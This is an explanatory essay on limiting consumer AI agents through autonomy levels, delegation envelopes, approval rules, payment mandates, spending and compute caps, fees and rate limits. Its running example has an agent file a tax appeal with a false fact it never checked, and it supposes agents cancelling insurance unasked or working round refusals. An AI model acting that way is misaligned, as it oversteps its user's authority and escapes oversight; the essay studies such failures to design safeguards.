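If the mistakes are independent, the county can plan for about 200 wrong forms. If the correlation is 1, there is a 99% chance that no form is wrong and a 1% chance that all 20,000 are. The county couldn't tell which situation it faces by testing one agent and finding a 1% error rate.

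If thousands of shopping agents use the same model to look for the best kettle under $50, many may choose the same one and it will sell out. A seller who works out how the model chooses can also write a product page to suit it, and win customers who would have chosen a different kettle if they had looked for themselves.

Shared judgment can be harmful even when it is good. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan used a model of hiring to show that firms can make worse decisions overall when they share one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method any of them would have used alone.

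It isn't clear how similar consumer agents' choices will be. The agents work for people with different houses and budgets, and their models usually include some randomness. In most of the cases Schmitz and colleagues collected, people submitted the requests themselves and so chose when to send them. But a provider with millions of users could create a surge by giving all its agents the same default.

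Timing is fairly easy to fix, because a provider can submit each appeal on a random day before its deadline. A shared mistake is harder to fix, since a second copy of the same model may well approve the first copy's error. The provider could have people check 100 of the forms before releasing the rest. If all 20,000 contained the same mistake, the checkers could find it in the first form they read.

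## How much may an agent decide without asking?

The homeowner could have corrected her appeal if the agent had asked about the basement before filing. But an agent that asked about everything would leave her doing much of the work herself. So someone has to decide which acts need her approval, and it would help to know how often people notice mistakes in what they're asked to approve.

### Levels of autonomy

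In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade an agent by how much it leaves for its user to do. They name each of their five levels after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | How the tax appeal would go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The homeowner runs the appeal and asks the agent to look up a sale price or tidy a paragraph |
| 2 | Collaborator | They agree a plan and divide the work, and she can edit or take over any part of it |
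| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the appeal but asks which houses she thinks are comparable and what has changed in hers |
| 4 | Approver | The agent makes those choices itself and stops only for her password and her approval of the finished form |
| 5 | Observer | The agent files the appeal, and she can only read its log or switch it off |

The same model could work at any of these levels. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each step.

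For the homeowner, the important difference is between levels 3 and 4. At level 3 the agent would probably ask about her basement. At level 4 it copies "unfinished" from the old listing and shows her a completed form, which she may not read closely. Feng and colleagues think level 4 suits tasks with many low-stakes decisions, such as choosing a kettle.

They also propose *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given setting. A developer would submit the agent and evidence of how it behaves to an outside body, which would run its own tests. Adding a tool could invalidate the certificate.

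To find an agent's autonomy level, a tester would first give it tasks with no human help. If it failed too many, the tester would offer approvals, then advice, and so on until it succeeded often enough, and the level would depend on the least help it needed. An agent that never asks anything and often gets things wrong would receive a low level because it would need a lot of help to pass, even though nothing in its design stops it from acting alone. So the certifier would also have to check when the agent stops to ask.

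### The delegation envelope

A level describes how an agent works in general, but the homeowner may want it to buy a kettle without asking and to check with them before it files a form. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) offers a way to write this down as a *delegation envelope*, the set of acts that the agent may carry out without asking. The agent asks about acts at the edge of the envelope. For acts outside it, the agent refuses or passes the decision to someone with more authority.

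If *A* is the set of acts available to the agent, the envelope is

D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

The symbol ∧ means "and", so an act must meet all four conditions:

- σ: it is what the user asked for.
- ε: it rests on acceptable evidence.
- π: it follows a permitted method.
- ι: it is within the authority she has granted.

Suppose the homeowner has asked for an electric kettle and authorised purchases under $50. The agent can buy one for $30 without asking her again if the price comes from the shop's current page and the agent uses the ordinary checkout. For the appeal, the agent lacks acceptable evidence if she has said that facts about the house must come from her or from county records, because it took its information about the basement from an old listing. It also lacks the authority to sign the appeal if she has reserved the signing of official statements for herself.

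Writing the conditions down helps partly because it shows what is missing. If the instructions had contained a blank space for the type of hob, the agent would have had a reason to ask before ordering a stovetop kettle.

The formula puts every act either inside or outside the envelope, so it doesn't set the width of the edge. The homeowner would have to set that herself, for example by telling the agent to ask about kettles between $50 and $60 and ignore any that cost more.

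Approving each step separately isn't always enough either. The agent may be allowed to cancel her internet contract and to sign a cheaper one, but if it cancels first she could spend two weeks offline. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a condition on the whole sequence, which can cover the order of steps and their combined risk.

### Requiring more confidence for more serious acts

An agent often can't be certain that the four conditions hold, because it has to interpret vague instructions and web pages of uneven quality. In a second version of the envelope, it acts if the conditions are probably met, and the required probability depends on what is at stake:

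Dα = {a ∈ A : Pr[σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)] ≥ α(R(a))}

*R(a)* is the severity of the act, and α is the confidence the act requires, which never falls as severity rises. If the four conditions are independent and each is 99.5% likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold is about 98%.

Armesto and Kolb don't say how to choose α. One reasonable method is to compare the expected loss from acting with the cost of asking. If *p* is the probability that the act is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong and *c* the cost of asking, the agent should act alone when

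p ≥ 1 − c/L

If a question takes the homeowner three minutes and her time is worth $20 an hour, asking costs her $1. A wrong kettle that she can't return loses her $30, so the agent should be at least 96.7% confident before buying one without asking. A false appeal might cost her $2,000 in back taxes, penalties and time, which raises the threshold to 99.95%. An agent that is 98% confident about each decision should therefore buy the kettle but ask before filing the appeal.

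The weak point is *p*, because the agent that trusted the old listing might have reported 99.99% confidence in it. Armesto and Kolb present their framework as a research agenda and haven't tested it on a working agent. For legal filings, a rule that the agent always asks is safer than a threshold because it doesn't depend on the agent's estimate of its own reliability. Software outside the model could enforce the rule by blocking any filing she hasn't approved.

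### Do people check what they approve?

The calculation also assumes that the homeowner will spot the mistake if the agent asks her. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve people supervise a web agent on errands much like hers. The participants worked for a large technology company and already knew about agents. They could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser and read a log of what it did.

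One errand was to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket. The person and agent together got this wrong in one of nine completed attempts. In that attempt, the participant believed the log, which showed that the agent had added three items, but the basket held only two. Another errand was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer.

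The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another twelve people found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly improved, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. A study this small could easily miss a moderate gain in accuracy, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a clearer summary will make people better at checking.

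People seem to pay less attention to permission requests after approving many of them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, because a perfectly careful person would also approve 97% if only the other 3% were dangerous.

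Anthropic also ran an experiment that gives much better evidence. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had no code of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than a homeowner whose card the agent is using. Anthropic was also justifying its decision to replace most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that asking for constant approval doesn't work, but points out that the check still let 11% through.

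Suppose the homeowner were no better than those testers and caught only 13.6% of mistakes. At 98% confidence, the appeal has an expected loss of $40. Asking her would reduce that loss by $5.44 and use $1 of her time. Asking is still worthwhile, but her approval shouldn't be the only safeguard, because $34.56 of the expected loss remains.

### When agents produce more than people can review

Even a careful reviewer has limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. It measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts them.

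The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. It made up most of the difference with automated review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer responded to the extra work by approving roughly twice as many pull requests without comment, while still commenting on about three a month.

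It's less clear that this did any harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He et al. warn that reversals miss many defects and problems that build up slowly. The study also covered only one company, which was unusually keen on AI, and its developers chose when to start using the tools.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in public code from 224 organisations. For people who run fleets of agents, the share of pull requests with a formal human review fell below 30%, compared with roughly 80% for work with no sign of AI. Agents can't explain all of this gap, because the share for these people was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any agents.

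The homeowner has no colleagues to review her agent's work. If she uses it for her insurance, phone contract, energy bills and taxes at once, she will have more to approve in the same amount of time.

### Fewer and better questions

Critics of approval requirements argue that they remove the benefit of delegating, which is true if the agent asks at every step. An appeal with 60 steps, at two minutes each, would take two of the ten hours the agent was supposed to save. In *Beyond Code Generation*, Bhati (2026) makes the same point about software. If a person must read every line, a company can't ship more code than its people can read, so Bhati would make review depend on the risk of each change.

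Approving each step also becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Among customers' agents in Anthropic's February study, a human appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. But programmers using Anthropic's own coding agent interrupted it more often as tasks became more complex. The company argues against any legal requirement that a person approve every action, and prefers to focus on whether a person can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the evidence on approval fatigue supports it.

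An agent can also stop when it is unsure. Anthropic's programming agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A delegation envelope requires roughly this behaviour when an agent reaches the envelope's limits, although Anthropic doesn't know whether its agent stopped at the right moments.

Asking people about larger decisions may get them to pay more attention. Users who approved 97% of individual commands rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, which suggests that they read the plans. It doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous one, because they may have rejected many plans as a matter of taste.

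The homeowner could let her agent do all the research for the appeal and ask her one question before filing: "The form says your basement is unfinished. Is that right?" Answering would take her seconds, and she knows her basement better than the agent does. People checking an aquarium's prices had no such advantage, so she might do better than they did, though nobody seems to have tested this. The agent would also have to recognize which of the dozens of facts on the form is doubtful, in this case the basement.

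So the objection about lost benefits has a good answer when an agent asks rarely and about things its user knows, but a weaker one when the user couldn't judge the decision without redoing the work.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) would rule out the top of the scale in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They argue that the more control people give up, the more can go wrong. A model that only picks a tool can pick the wrong one. In an agent that takes many steps, one error can lead to others, and an agent with no fixed constraints could override human control. They worry most about safety, and about misplaced trust that leads people to hand over more control. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control.

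They reached this view by reviewing products and earlier research, and didn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm. They acknowledge that autonomy can bring benefits, such as more help for disabled people.

The scope of a ban on fully autonomous agents depends on how they are defined. Mitchell and colleagues define them as agents that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". The homeowner's agent might write a short program to compare house sales. If it can run that program only in a closed environment with no access to her accounts, it is constrained, so a ban needn't affect it. But the summary table in their paper puts any model that creates and runs new code at the highest level of autonomy. A law that used the table's wording would cover programming agents that people use every day, including those whose users approve every command.

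In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, an automated check did better than human control, which is a reason to doubt that a person clicking "approve" provides much control. But the check was itself a constraint that the agent couldn't set aside, so the result doesn't show that agents are safe without limits and needn't count against Mitchell and colleagues.

None of the homeowner's errands requires an agent that can escape its constraints, so she would lose very little from a narrow ban. Feng and colleagues see only limited uses for their level 5, such as in closed test environments or with information too complex for a user to help with.

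### Legal ceilings on agency

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) want the law to limit a property of the agent itself, which they call agency. They propose to measure three parts of it.

*Preference rigidity* is how consistently the agent keeps to its own preferences regardless of what the task requires, for example by always favouring one kind of kettle. *Independent operation* is how far it proceeds on assumptions when it could ask, as the homeowner's agent did about her basement. *Goal persistence* is how hard it keeps trying when blocked. An agent needs some persistence to get through a tax form that times out, but too much could lead it to look for a way round a refusal.

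Boddy and Joseph would measure these inside the model. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. A *probe* is a simple statistical tool trained to read one property from activations. Chen and colleagues (2024) used probes to find and change how a chatbot internally represented its user's age and education. Boddy and Joseph expect the same method would work for agency.

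Each part of agency would have a slider running from −1 to 1. Suppose a regulator sets a target for persistence. One probe reads the current score, and another supplies a direction *v* in which the activations change as persistence rises. The system then adjusts the activations *h*:

h ← h + αv

Here α is the size of the adjustment, unrelated to the confidence threshold above. A controller changes α until the first probe's score reaches the target.

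Regulators could then require tests before release and set lower limits for sensitive uses. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher scores. Nobody could develop or deploy an agent that scored above a hard ceiling. Boddy and Joseph compare this ceiling to emission standards for pollution and thresholds for nuclear material.

Regulators can measure any car's nitrogen oxide emissions in grams per kilometre, but agency has no comparable unit. Boddy and Joseph propose calibrating the sliders on a standard set of tests so that scores mean the same thing across models. They haven't shown that this works, and they say their approach needs empirical validation.

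Manufacturers can also design a product to pass the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Boddy and Joseph think tests that read a model's activations would be harder to cheat than tests of its behaviour. They may be right, but regulators would need access to every model's internals, including those that companies prefer to keep secret.

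Capping each agent's agency wouldn't limit how many appeals the county receives, just as an emission standard for each car doesn't limit how many cars people drive.

Researchers don't agree on what to measure, either. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects several scales. In one, "consultant" is level 2 and means an AI that gives advice when asked, while in Feng and colleagues' scale it is level 3 and means a user who advises the AI. Feng and colleagues also define "agency" as the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on an agent's tools. Boddy and Joseph's definition of agency includes independence from the user, which Feng and colleagues call "autonomy".

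A company or certifier can handle this disagreement by choosing one scale and stating it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that organisations build for their own use, adopts the five levels from Feng and colleagues and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels. The disagreement is a serious problem for a legal ceiling, because a developer's agent could be banned under one scale and allowed under another.

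Context is the other difficulty, since the same independence is harmless when an agent chooses a kettle and risky when it signs a statement to a public office. Boddy and Joseph's lower limits for sensitive uses partly address this, but the homeowner's agent does both jobs in one afternoon. A delegation envelope handles the difference better because its conditions apply to each act. A law could likewise require agents to get the user's approval before filing a sworn statement, and a regulator could test compliance without examining the model's activations.

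## Can limits be set in money or computing cost?

A spending limit is easier to enforce than an approval rule, which works only if somebody reads the request properly. With a $50 cap, a bank's software can refuse a $180 payment for a coffee machine without evaluating the purchase. But people use "cost limit" to mean several different things, and a limit on one kind of cost may not restrict the others.

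A *spending cap*, such as the homeowner's $50 for a kettle, limits how much the agent may pay others on its user's behalf, and therefore how much the user can lose on purchases.

A *running-cost cap* limits what someone pays to run the agent. Much of that cost is for the AI model, which providers usually price by the token. A token is a chunk of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. The cap limits how much work the agent does, whether or not it buys anything.

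An *access charge* is what a receiving service charges for each act. It discourages requests that are worth less to the sender than the charge.

Suppose the agent visits 40 shops that each charge 5 cents a visit, uses $1.20 of computing and buys a $30 kettle. The homeowner and her provider together pay $33.20, but only $30 counts towards her cap. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, warns of a related confusion. "Token" can also mean a crypto-asset, so an agent may use up one kind of token while it reasons and pay a shop with another.

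### A payment mandate, field by field

A *payment mandate* is a signed record of the homeowner's spending instruction that other companies' software can check before any money moves. Google designed one of the main schemes, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), and later gave it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. The current version, 0.2, added support for purchases made while the user is away, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*.

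AP2 splits the permission into two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the shop checks it. The payment mandate covers what the agent may pay, and the company that supplies the payment details checks it, sometimes along with the card network. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample payment mandate for a pair of trainers, which the homeowner could adapt for her kettle.

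| Field | AP2's sample | The homeowner's version | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $0 to $200 | $0 to $50 | Buying a $180 coffee machine |
| Merchant | One named shop | A few shops she trusts | Paying an unknown seller |
| Expiry | One hour after creation | Friday evening | Buying a kettle after she has got one herself |
| Linked checkout | One model of trainer, one pair | One kettle from a short list | Spending the kettle money on a toaster |
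| Agent's key | A code that identifies this agent | The same | Another agent using a stolen mandate |
| Signature | The provider's | The provider's or her own | Anyone changing the terms afterwards |

After the agent chooses a kettle, the shop signs the basket. The agent then signs a second, "closed" mandate for that basket and its exact price, and sends it with the homeowner's original mandate. The payment company compares the two and refuses to pay if the price is too high, the shop isn't on the list or a signature is wrong.

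These checks have to run in ordinary code, because AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop hostile text from taking over a language model and treat every agent as a possible attacker. The screen where the homeowner approves the terms must also be outside the model's control.

The signature in the sample comes from the agent's provider, so it doesn't by itself prove that the user saw the terms. The shop has to trust that the provider showed them. AP2 also lets the user sign with her own credential, perhaps from her bank, so the shop doesn't have to trust every provider separately.

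The amount limit applies to each payment, and AP2 has separate conditions for repeat purchases and for a total budget. If the homeowner allowed $50 purchases on demand and set no budget or maximum number, her agent could spend $50 repeatedly. Dakota, a payments company, describes a similar problem in its documentation, where giving each payee its own budget means that adding a payee raises the total the agent can spend. A $50 cap at each of 40 shops allows $2,000, so Dakota requires an overall ceiling before a user can add another payee.

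Confusion over units could also change a spending limit. AP2 defines the amount range in whole cents, but its example gives a maximum of "100.50", which looks like dollars. If the homeowner's software wrote 5000 to mean $50 and the payment company's software read it as dollars, her cap would become $5,000. Errors like this are to be expected in a pre-release version, but developers often copy examples.

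AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends giving a mandate the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish. It also forbids an agent to present the same mandate twice unless it has received a rejection. Payment companies may refuse overlapping purchases but don't have to, so the software around the model has to enforce much of this rule. The specification doesn't cover how one agent would pass a mandate to another.

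### Card networks and ChatGPT Wallet

The card networks are working on the same problem. Mastercard and Google have developed Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record of who authorised what, which the shop, the customer and the card issuer can consult in a dispute (The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent*). Representatives of Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO group developing both schemes (Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue*, 2026).

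Ordinary card payments don't yet carry this information. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, issuers and networks don't routinely exchange what a consumer authorised an agent to do. So the homeowner's bank may see a $48 payment to a shop but can't tell that she wanted an electric kettle. EMVCo, which manages the card industry's shared technical specifications, has published a draft framework for exchanging this information and asked for comments.

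OpenAI announced ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026, initially for some US subscribers who use its dots. Before each purchase, the user sees the items, the total and the card, and approves with her face or fingerprint. The card network then issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one (The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*).

This protects the card from theft, but the user still has to notice that the kettle is the wrong kind. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*, OpenAI plans to let users set limits by amount, product category and period, but left these out of the first release. For now, a dot's user approves each purchase separately, which has the same weaknesses as other approvals that people give often.

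### Authority to spend and authority to judge

Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that even a perfect mandate is incomplete, because "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." Her example is an agent that plans a family holiday with a $5,000 budget. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts an offer from the airline's agent that removes the checked bags. Every payment is within the budget, and every company delivers what the agent ordered.

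Much of this happens because the conditions weren't written down. The homeowner could specify the dates, the bags and the distance to the beach, and Wagman herself suggests requiring the agent to ask before it buys anything nonrefundable. Developers can add new conditions to AP2, such as "works on an induction hob". If a shop's software doesn't recognise a condition, it has to treat the condition as unmet, so the purchase fails or goes back to the user. This is inconvenient, but better than ignoring the condition.

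No list of conditions will cover everything, though. A payment company can't check whether a hotel is one "the children will like", and a signature can't show whose interests the agent served. A provider could take a commission from a kettle maker and have its agents favour that maker's $48 model, and the purchase would pass every check under a $50 cap. Wagman says OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases at launch, but she expects business models to change and wants enforceable rules on paid influence.

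A spending cap still helps when an agent's judgment is poor, because it limits what a mistake can cost, and a lower cap limits it more. If 2% of purchases are a total loss, the expected loss is $1 on a $50 kettle and $100 on a $5,000 holiday. The homeowner can reasonably let her agent choose and buy the kettle on its own. For the holiday, she should either write down many more conditions or look at the booking before she pays, since a few minutes of her time are worth much less than $100. So Wagman's objection is a good reason to keep caps low where the agent has a lot of discretion, but a weak reason to do without them.

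Who pays when an agent misjudges within its cap is a matter of liability, which a mandate can supply evidence about but can't settle.

### Why a running-cost cap drifts

Spending caps are fairly stable, because the price of a kettle doesn't change much in a year. The price of computing can.

Suppose the homeowner's provider allows each agent $20 of computing a day and a typical task, such as comparing two phone contracts, costs $0.50, so the agent can do 40 tasks a day. If the cost of a task falls tenfold, the same $20 pays for 400. Shops and public offices may then receive ten times as many requests, even though nobody has raised the limit.

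Estimates of how fast prices are falling vary widely. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Epoch AI, 2025) compared the prices of models that reach the same score on a test. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50-fold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025), from MIT FutureTech, found a slower decline of about 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

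If the cost of the homeowner's tasks fell at these rates, her agent's $20 would go much further:

| Yearly fall in price | Tasks a day now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (MIT FutureTech, low) | 40 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 10-fold (MIT FutureTech, high) | 40 | 400 | 4,000 |
| 50-fold (Epoch, median) | 40 | 2,000 | 100,000 |

The last column is a calculation rather than a forecast. Both studies measure the price of matching a fixed score, but few people keep using an agent that is only as good as last year's. Zhu (August 2026) doubts that such figures apply to the price of a completed task.

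Cheaper tokens may not make tasks cheaper, because a newer agent may read more pages, check its own work and try again when it fails, all of which uses more tokens. If tokens cost a tenth as much but the new agent uses 20 times as many, a task that cost $0.50 now costs $1, and $20 pays for 20 tasks instead of 40. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that much of the progress on tests has come from models that cost more to run.

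A fixed spending cap may become looser or tighter over time, and the person who set it may not notice. It still works well as an emergency stop. With a $20 cap, an agent that gets stuck on a broken form and would otherwise retry it all night will stop once it has spent $20, whatever a token costs.

### Indexing the cap

A provider that wants to hold activity steady could tie the cap to the current cost of a task, much as governments tie pensions to prices. If *N* is the number of tasks a day it wants to allow and *C* is the average cost of completing one, the cap should be

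B = N × C

*C* should include the cost of failed attempts. If an attempt costs 4 cents and 80% of attempts succeed, each completed task costs 5 cents on average. For 40 tasks a day, the cap would fall from $20 to $2.

To measure *C*, the provider could run its agents on a fixed set of errands, such as finding a kettle, comparing two insurance quotes and drafting a tax appeal. It would have to repeat this fairly often as prices fall. If they fall tenfold over a year at a steady rate, an agent whose cap allows 40 tasks a day could reach about 48 before the next adjustment if the provider adjusts the cap monthly, or about 71 if it does so quarterly.

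Indexing works less well across many providers. If a regulator set the cap to cover 40 tasks at the average agent's costs, an agent running on a model that costs a fifth of the average could do 200. The regulator could instead cap computation, measured in the basic calculations a model performs, so that discounts and cheaper chips wouldn't affect the limit. But better algorithms let a model do the same work with less computation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this improvement is roughly threefold a year, so an amount of computation that covers 40 tasks now would cover about 120 a year later.

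An indexed cap also requires the provider to know how many tasks its agents complete, and if it knows that, it could limit the tasks directly.

### Fees, deposits and proof of work

A receiving service can't see what an agent costs to run, but it can add a cost of its own.

The simplest limit is a fee for each request. Small fees used to be impractical online because a card payment often costs the seller around 30 cents before any percentage fee. Newer systems avoid this. Gong describes one of these, x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets software pay small sums over the web. Agents can use it to pay for access to a service.

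With a refundable deposit, the sender pays the same amount but gets it back if the request turns out to be genuine. Candidates for the UK Parliament, for example, pay £500 and get it back if they win more than 5% of the vote.

*Proof of work* requires a visitor's computer to spend time on a calculation. The service sends a random string of characters, and the computer has to find a number that, when scrambled together with the string by a standard formula, gives a result beginning with a certain number of zeros. The computer can only find it by trial and error, which might take a million attempts, while the service can check the answer with one calculation. In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring computing time to send an email, to discourage junk mail. Since 2025, many websites have used the tool Anubis to give similar puzzles to visitors that may be AI crawlers.

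Suppose someone uses agents to send a million speculative refund claims to shops. Each claim costs a tenth of a cent to produce and has a one in 1,000 chance of winning $20, so it is worth 2 cents on average. With no charge for sending claims, the sender makes about $19,000. A shopper who is owed $20 sends only one claim.

| Charge per claim | The genuine shopper | A million speculative claims |
|---|---|---|
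| 5-cent fee | Pays 5 cents | Pay $50,000 |
| 5-cent deposit, returned to winners | Gets her 5 cents back | Lose $49,950 |
| One-second puzzle | Waits one second | Need 278 hours of computing, or about $11 |

The fee turns his $19,000 profit into a $31,000 loss and barely affects the shopper. The deposit costs her slightly less and costs him nearly as much. But a small charge deters only requests that are worth very little. If one claim in 100 succeeded, each would be worth 20 cents on average, and he would still make $149,000 after paying the fee.

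The puzzle hardly deters him, because computing is so cheap. The $11 assumes he rents a processor for 4 cents an hour. At that price, a puzzle that cost him 5 cents would take 75 minutes, and the shopper would have to wait that long too, or longer on an old phone. Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton reached a similar conclusion about email in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004). Proof of work may still discourage a crawler that would load millions of pages of little value, but the service has to keep making the puzzles harder as computers get faster.

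### Who is priced out

The charge works in the refund example because one person pays for a million requests. It works much less well when a million people send one request each. If 20,000 households each appeal their property tax, a fee of 5 cents per appeal deters none of them.

A fee that covered the county's staff time would be about $100, which is everything that a neighbour with a small house might save in the first year. Even half that amount changes who appeals. If an agent prepares an appeal for $1, the lowest chance of winning at which it is worth filing is:

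| | No charge | $50 fee | $50 deposit, returned to winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowner, who would save $480 | 0.2% | 10.6% | 9.6% |
| Neighbour, who would save $100 | 1% | 51% | 34% |

With the fee, the homeowner appeals even if she will probably lose, while her neighbour gives up a case he has an even chance of winning. A deposit is better for him because he gets it back if he wins, but he still has to find $50 and risk losing it. The county also shouldn't keep the deposits from appeals it rejects, since that would give it a reason to reject them.

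The UK's experience with employment tribunal fees suggests that these concerns are realistic. From July 2013, the government charged people up to £1,200 to bring a claim against an employer, partly to discourage weak claims. Claims fell by about two thirds. When the Supreme Court struck down the fees in *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), it noted that the success rate had also fallen. Other changes, such as a new conciliation step in 2014, may explain part of this. But if the fees had mainly removed weak claims, the success rate should have risen.

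A public office could waive the charge for people on low incomes, but would then have to check incomes. It could also give each household one free appeal and charge for any more, which would deter mass filing by one sender but not single appeals from 20,000 households. A shop can more easily justify a small fee, because the homeowner can go elsewhere.

### Harm that costs almost nothing

Money is a good measure of the harm from a bad purchase, since a user whose agent buys the wrong $50 kettle can usually lose only about $50. Computing cost is a rough guide to how much an agent does. Neither is a good guide to the harm from other acts, because an agent can write a false statement on the user's tax form, or an insulting message to the user's employer, for less than a cent.

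A spending cap can even fail to prevent an act that costs her a lot, because it limits only what she pays out. Suppose the agent notices that cancelling her home insurance would save her $1,500 a year. Cancelling takes one email and no payment, so an agent with a spending cap of $0 could do it. If the house then burned down, she could lose several hundred thousand dollars.

The same agent might use $15 of computing to work out whether a heat pump would save her money over the next ten years, which would harm nobody. A running-cost cap of $10 would stop the heat pump calculation and allow the email.

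## Can limits be set by counting actions?

By counting actions, the homeowner can treat the heat pump calculation and the insurance email differently. She could let her agent calculate without limit but allow it no cancellations, so that it has to ask her before ending any contract. Cheaper computing wouldn't loosen either rule. But she still has to decide which actions to count and how many to allow.

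### What to count

Each unit tracks some harms and misses others.

| Unit | Harm it tracks | Harm it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests, such as page loads | Load on a website | A single false form |
| Completed transactions, such as orders or filings | Staff work, money spent, scarce goods taken | Thousands of page loads that lead to no order |
| Irreversible acts, such as cancelling a policy | Damage the user can't undo | Load, and many small losses |
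| Running time | Long periods in which nobody looks at what the agent is doing | How much it does in each hour |
| Agents running at once | Sudden peaks, and more work than one person can supervise | One agent that works all night |

Even requests are hard to count as equal units, because looking up one record takes a server much less work than searching millions. Crossref, which runs a database of scholarly publications, began setting its limits by type of request in July 2026 (*Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability*, 2026). Whether an action is reversible also depends on the circumstances. Buying a kettle is reversible only if the shop accepts returns, so the agent would have to read the returns policy before it knew which allowance to use.

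### The token bucket

Many websites limit requests with a method called a *token bucket*. The tokens here are permits, unrelated to the chunks of text that model providers charge for. Each visitor has a bucket that holds up to *b* permits. Every request uses one, and new permits arrive at a steady rate *r* until the bucket is full. A visitor whose bucket is empty has to wait. In a period *t*, she can use at most the permits she started with plus those that arrive:

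maximum requests = b + rt

This lets her open ten kettles in ten tabs without letting her keep up that speed. With 10 permits and a new one every 30 seconds, the limits are:

| | Time active | Maximum requests |
|---|---|---|
| A person shopping | 2 hours | 250 |
| One agent | 24 hours | 2,890 |
| Ten agents, each with its own bucket | 24 hours | 28,900 |

Every agent in the table obeys the same speed limit as the person, but together the ten agents can make about 116 times as many requests. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) quotes the Wikipedia editor Ilyas Lebleu, who had the same worry about agents that edit articles: "An AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day."

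A human pace therefore needs a daily quota as well as a speed limit. The quota also has to apply to the person, since ten agents with 250 requests each would still make 2,500. (That requires the service to know which agents belong to her, which is a separate problem.)

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has considered combining hourly and daily limits. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *API rate limits*, a discussion from spring 2026, a developer proposed letting established users make 100,000 requests an hour but only 240,000 a day. A user could work at the full hourly rate for 2.4 hours a day, while a program that ran nonstop could average only 10,000 requests an hour.

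Counting actions by account can also prevent a person from multiplying her quota by creating more apps. Spotify's *Web API Changelog* (2026) records that the company raised the number of apps a developer may create from one to 25 and made all of a developer's apps in development share one quota. With a separate quota for each app, a developer could have made 25 times as many requests.

### Choosing a human-like number

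The figure of 250 requests is from an invented example. A shop could set a real limit by counting the pages each customer loaded per day before agents became common and choosing a high percentile. At the 99.9th percentile, one customer in 1,000 would have exceeded the limit.

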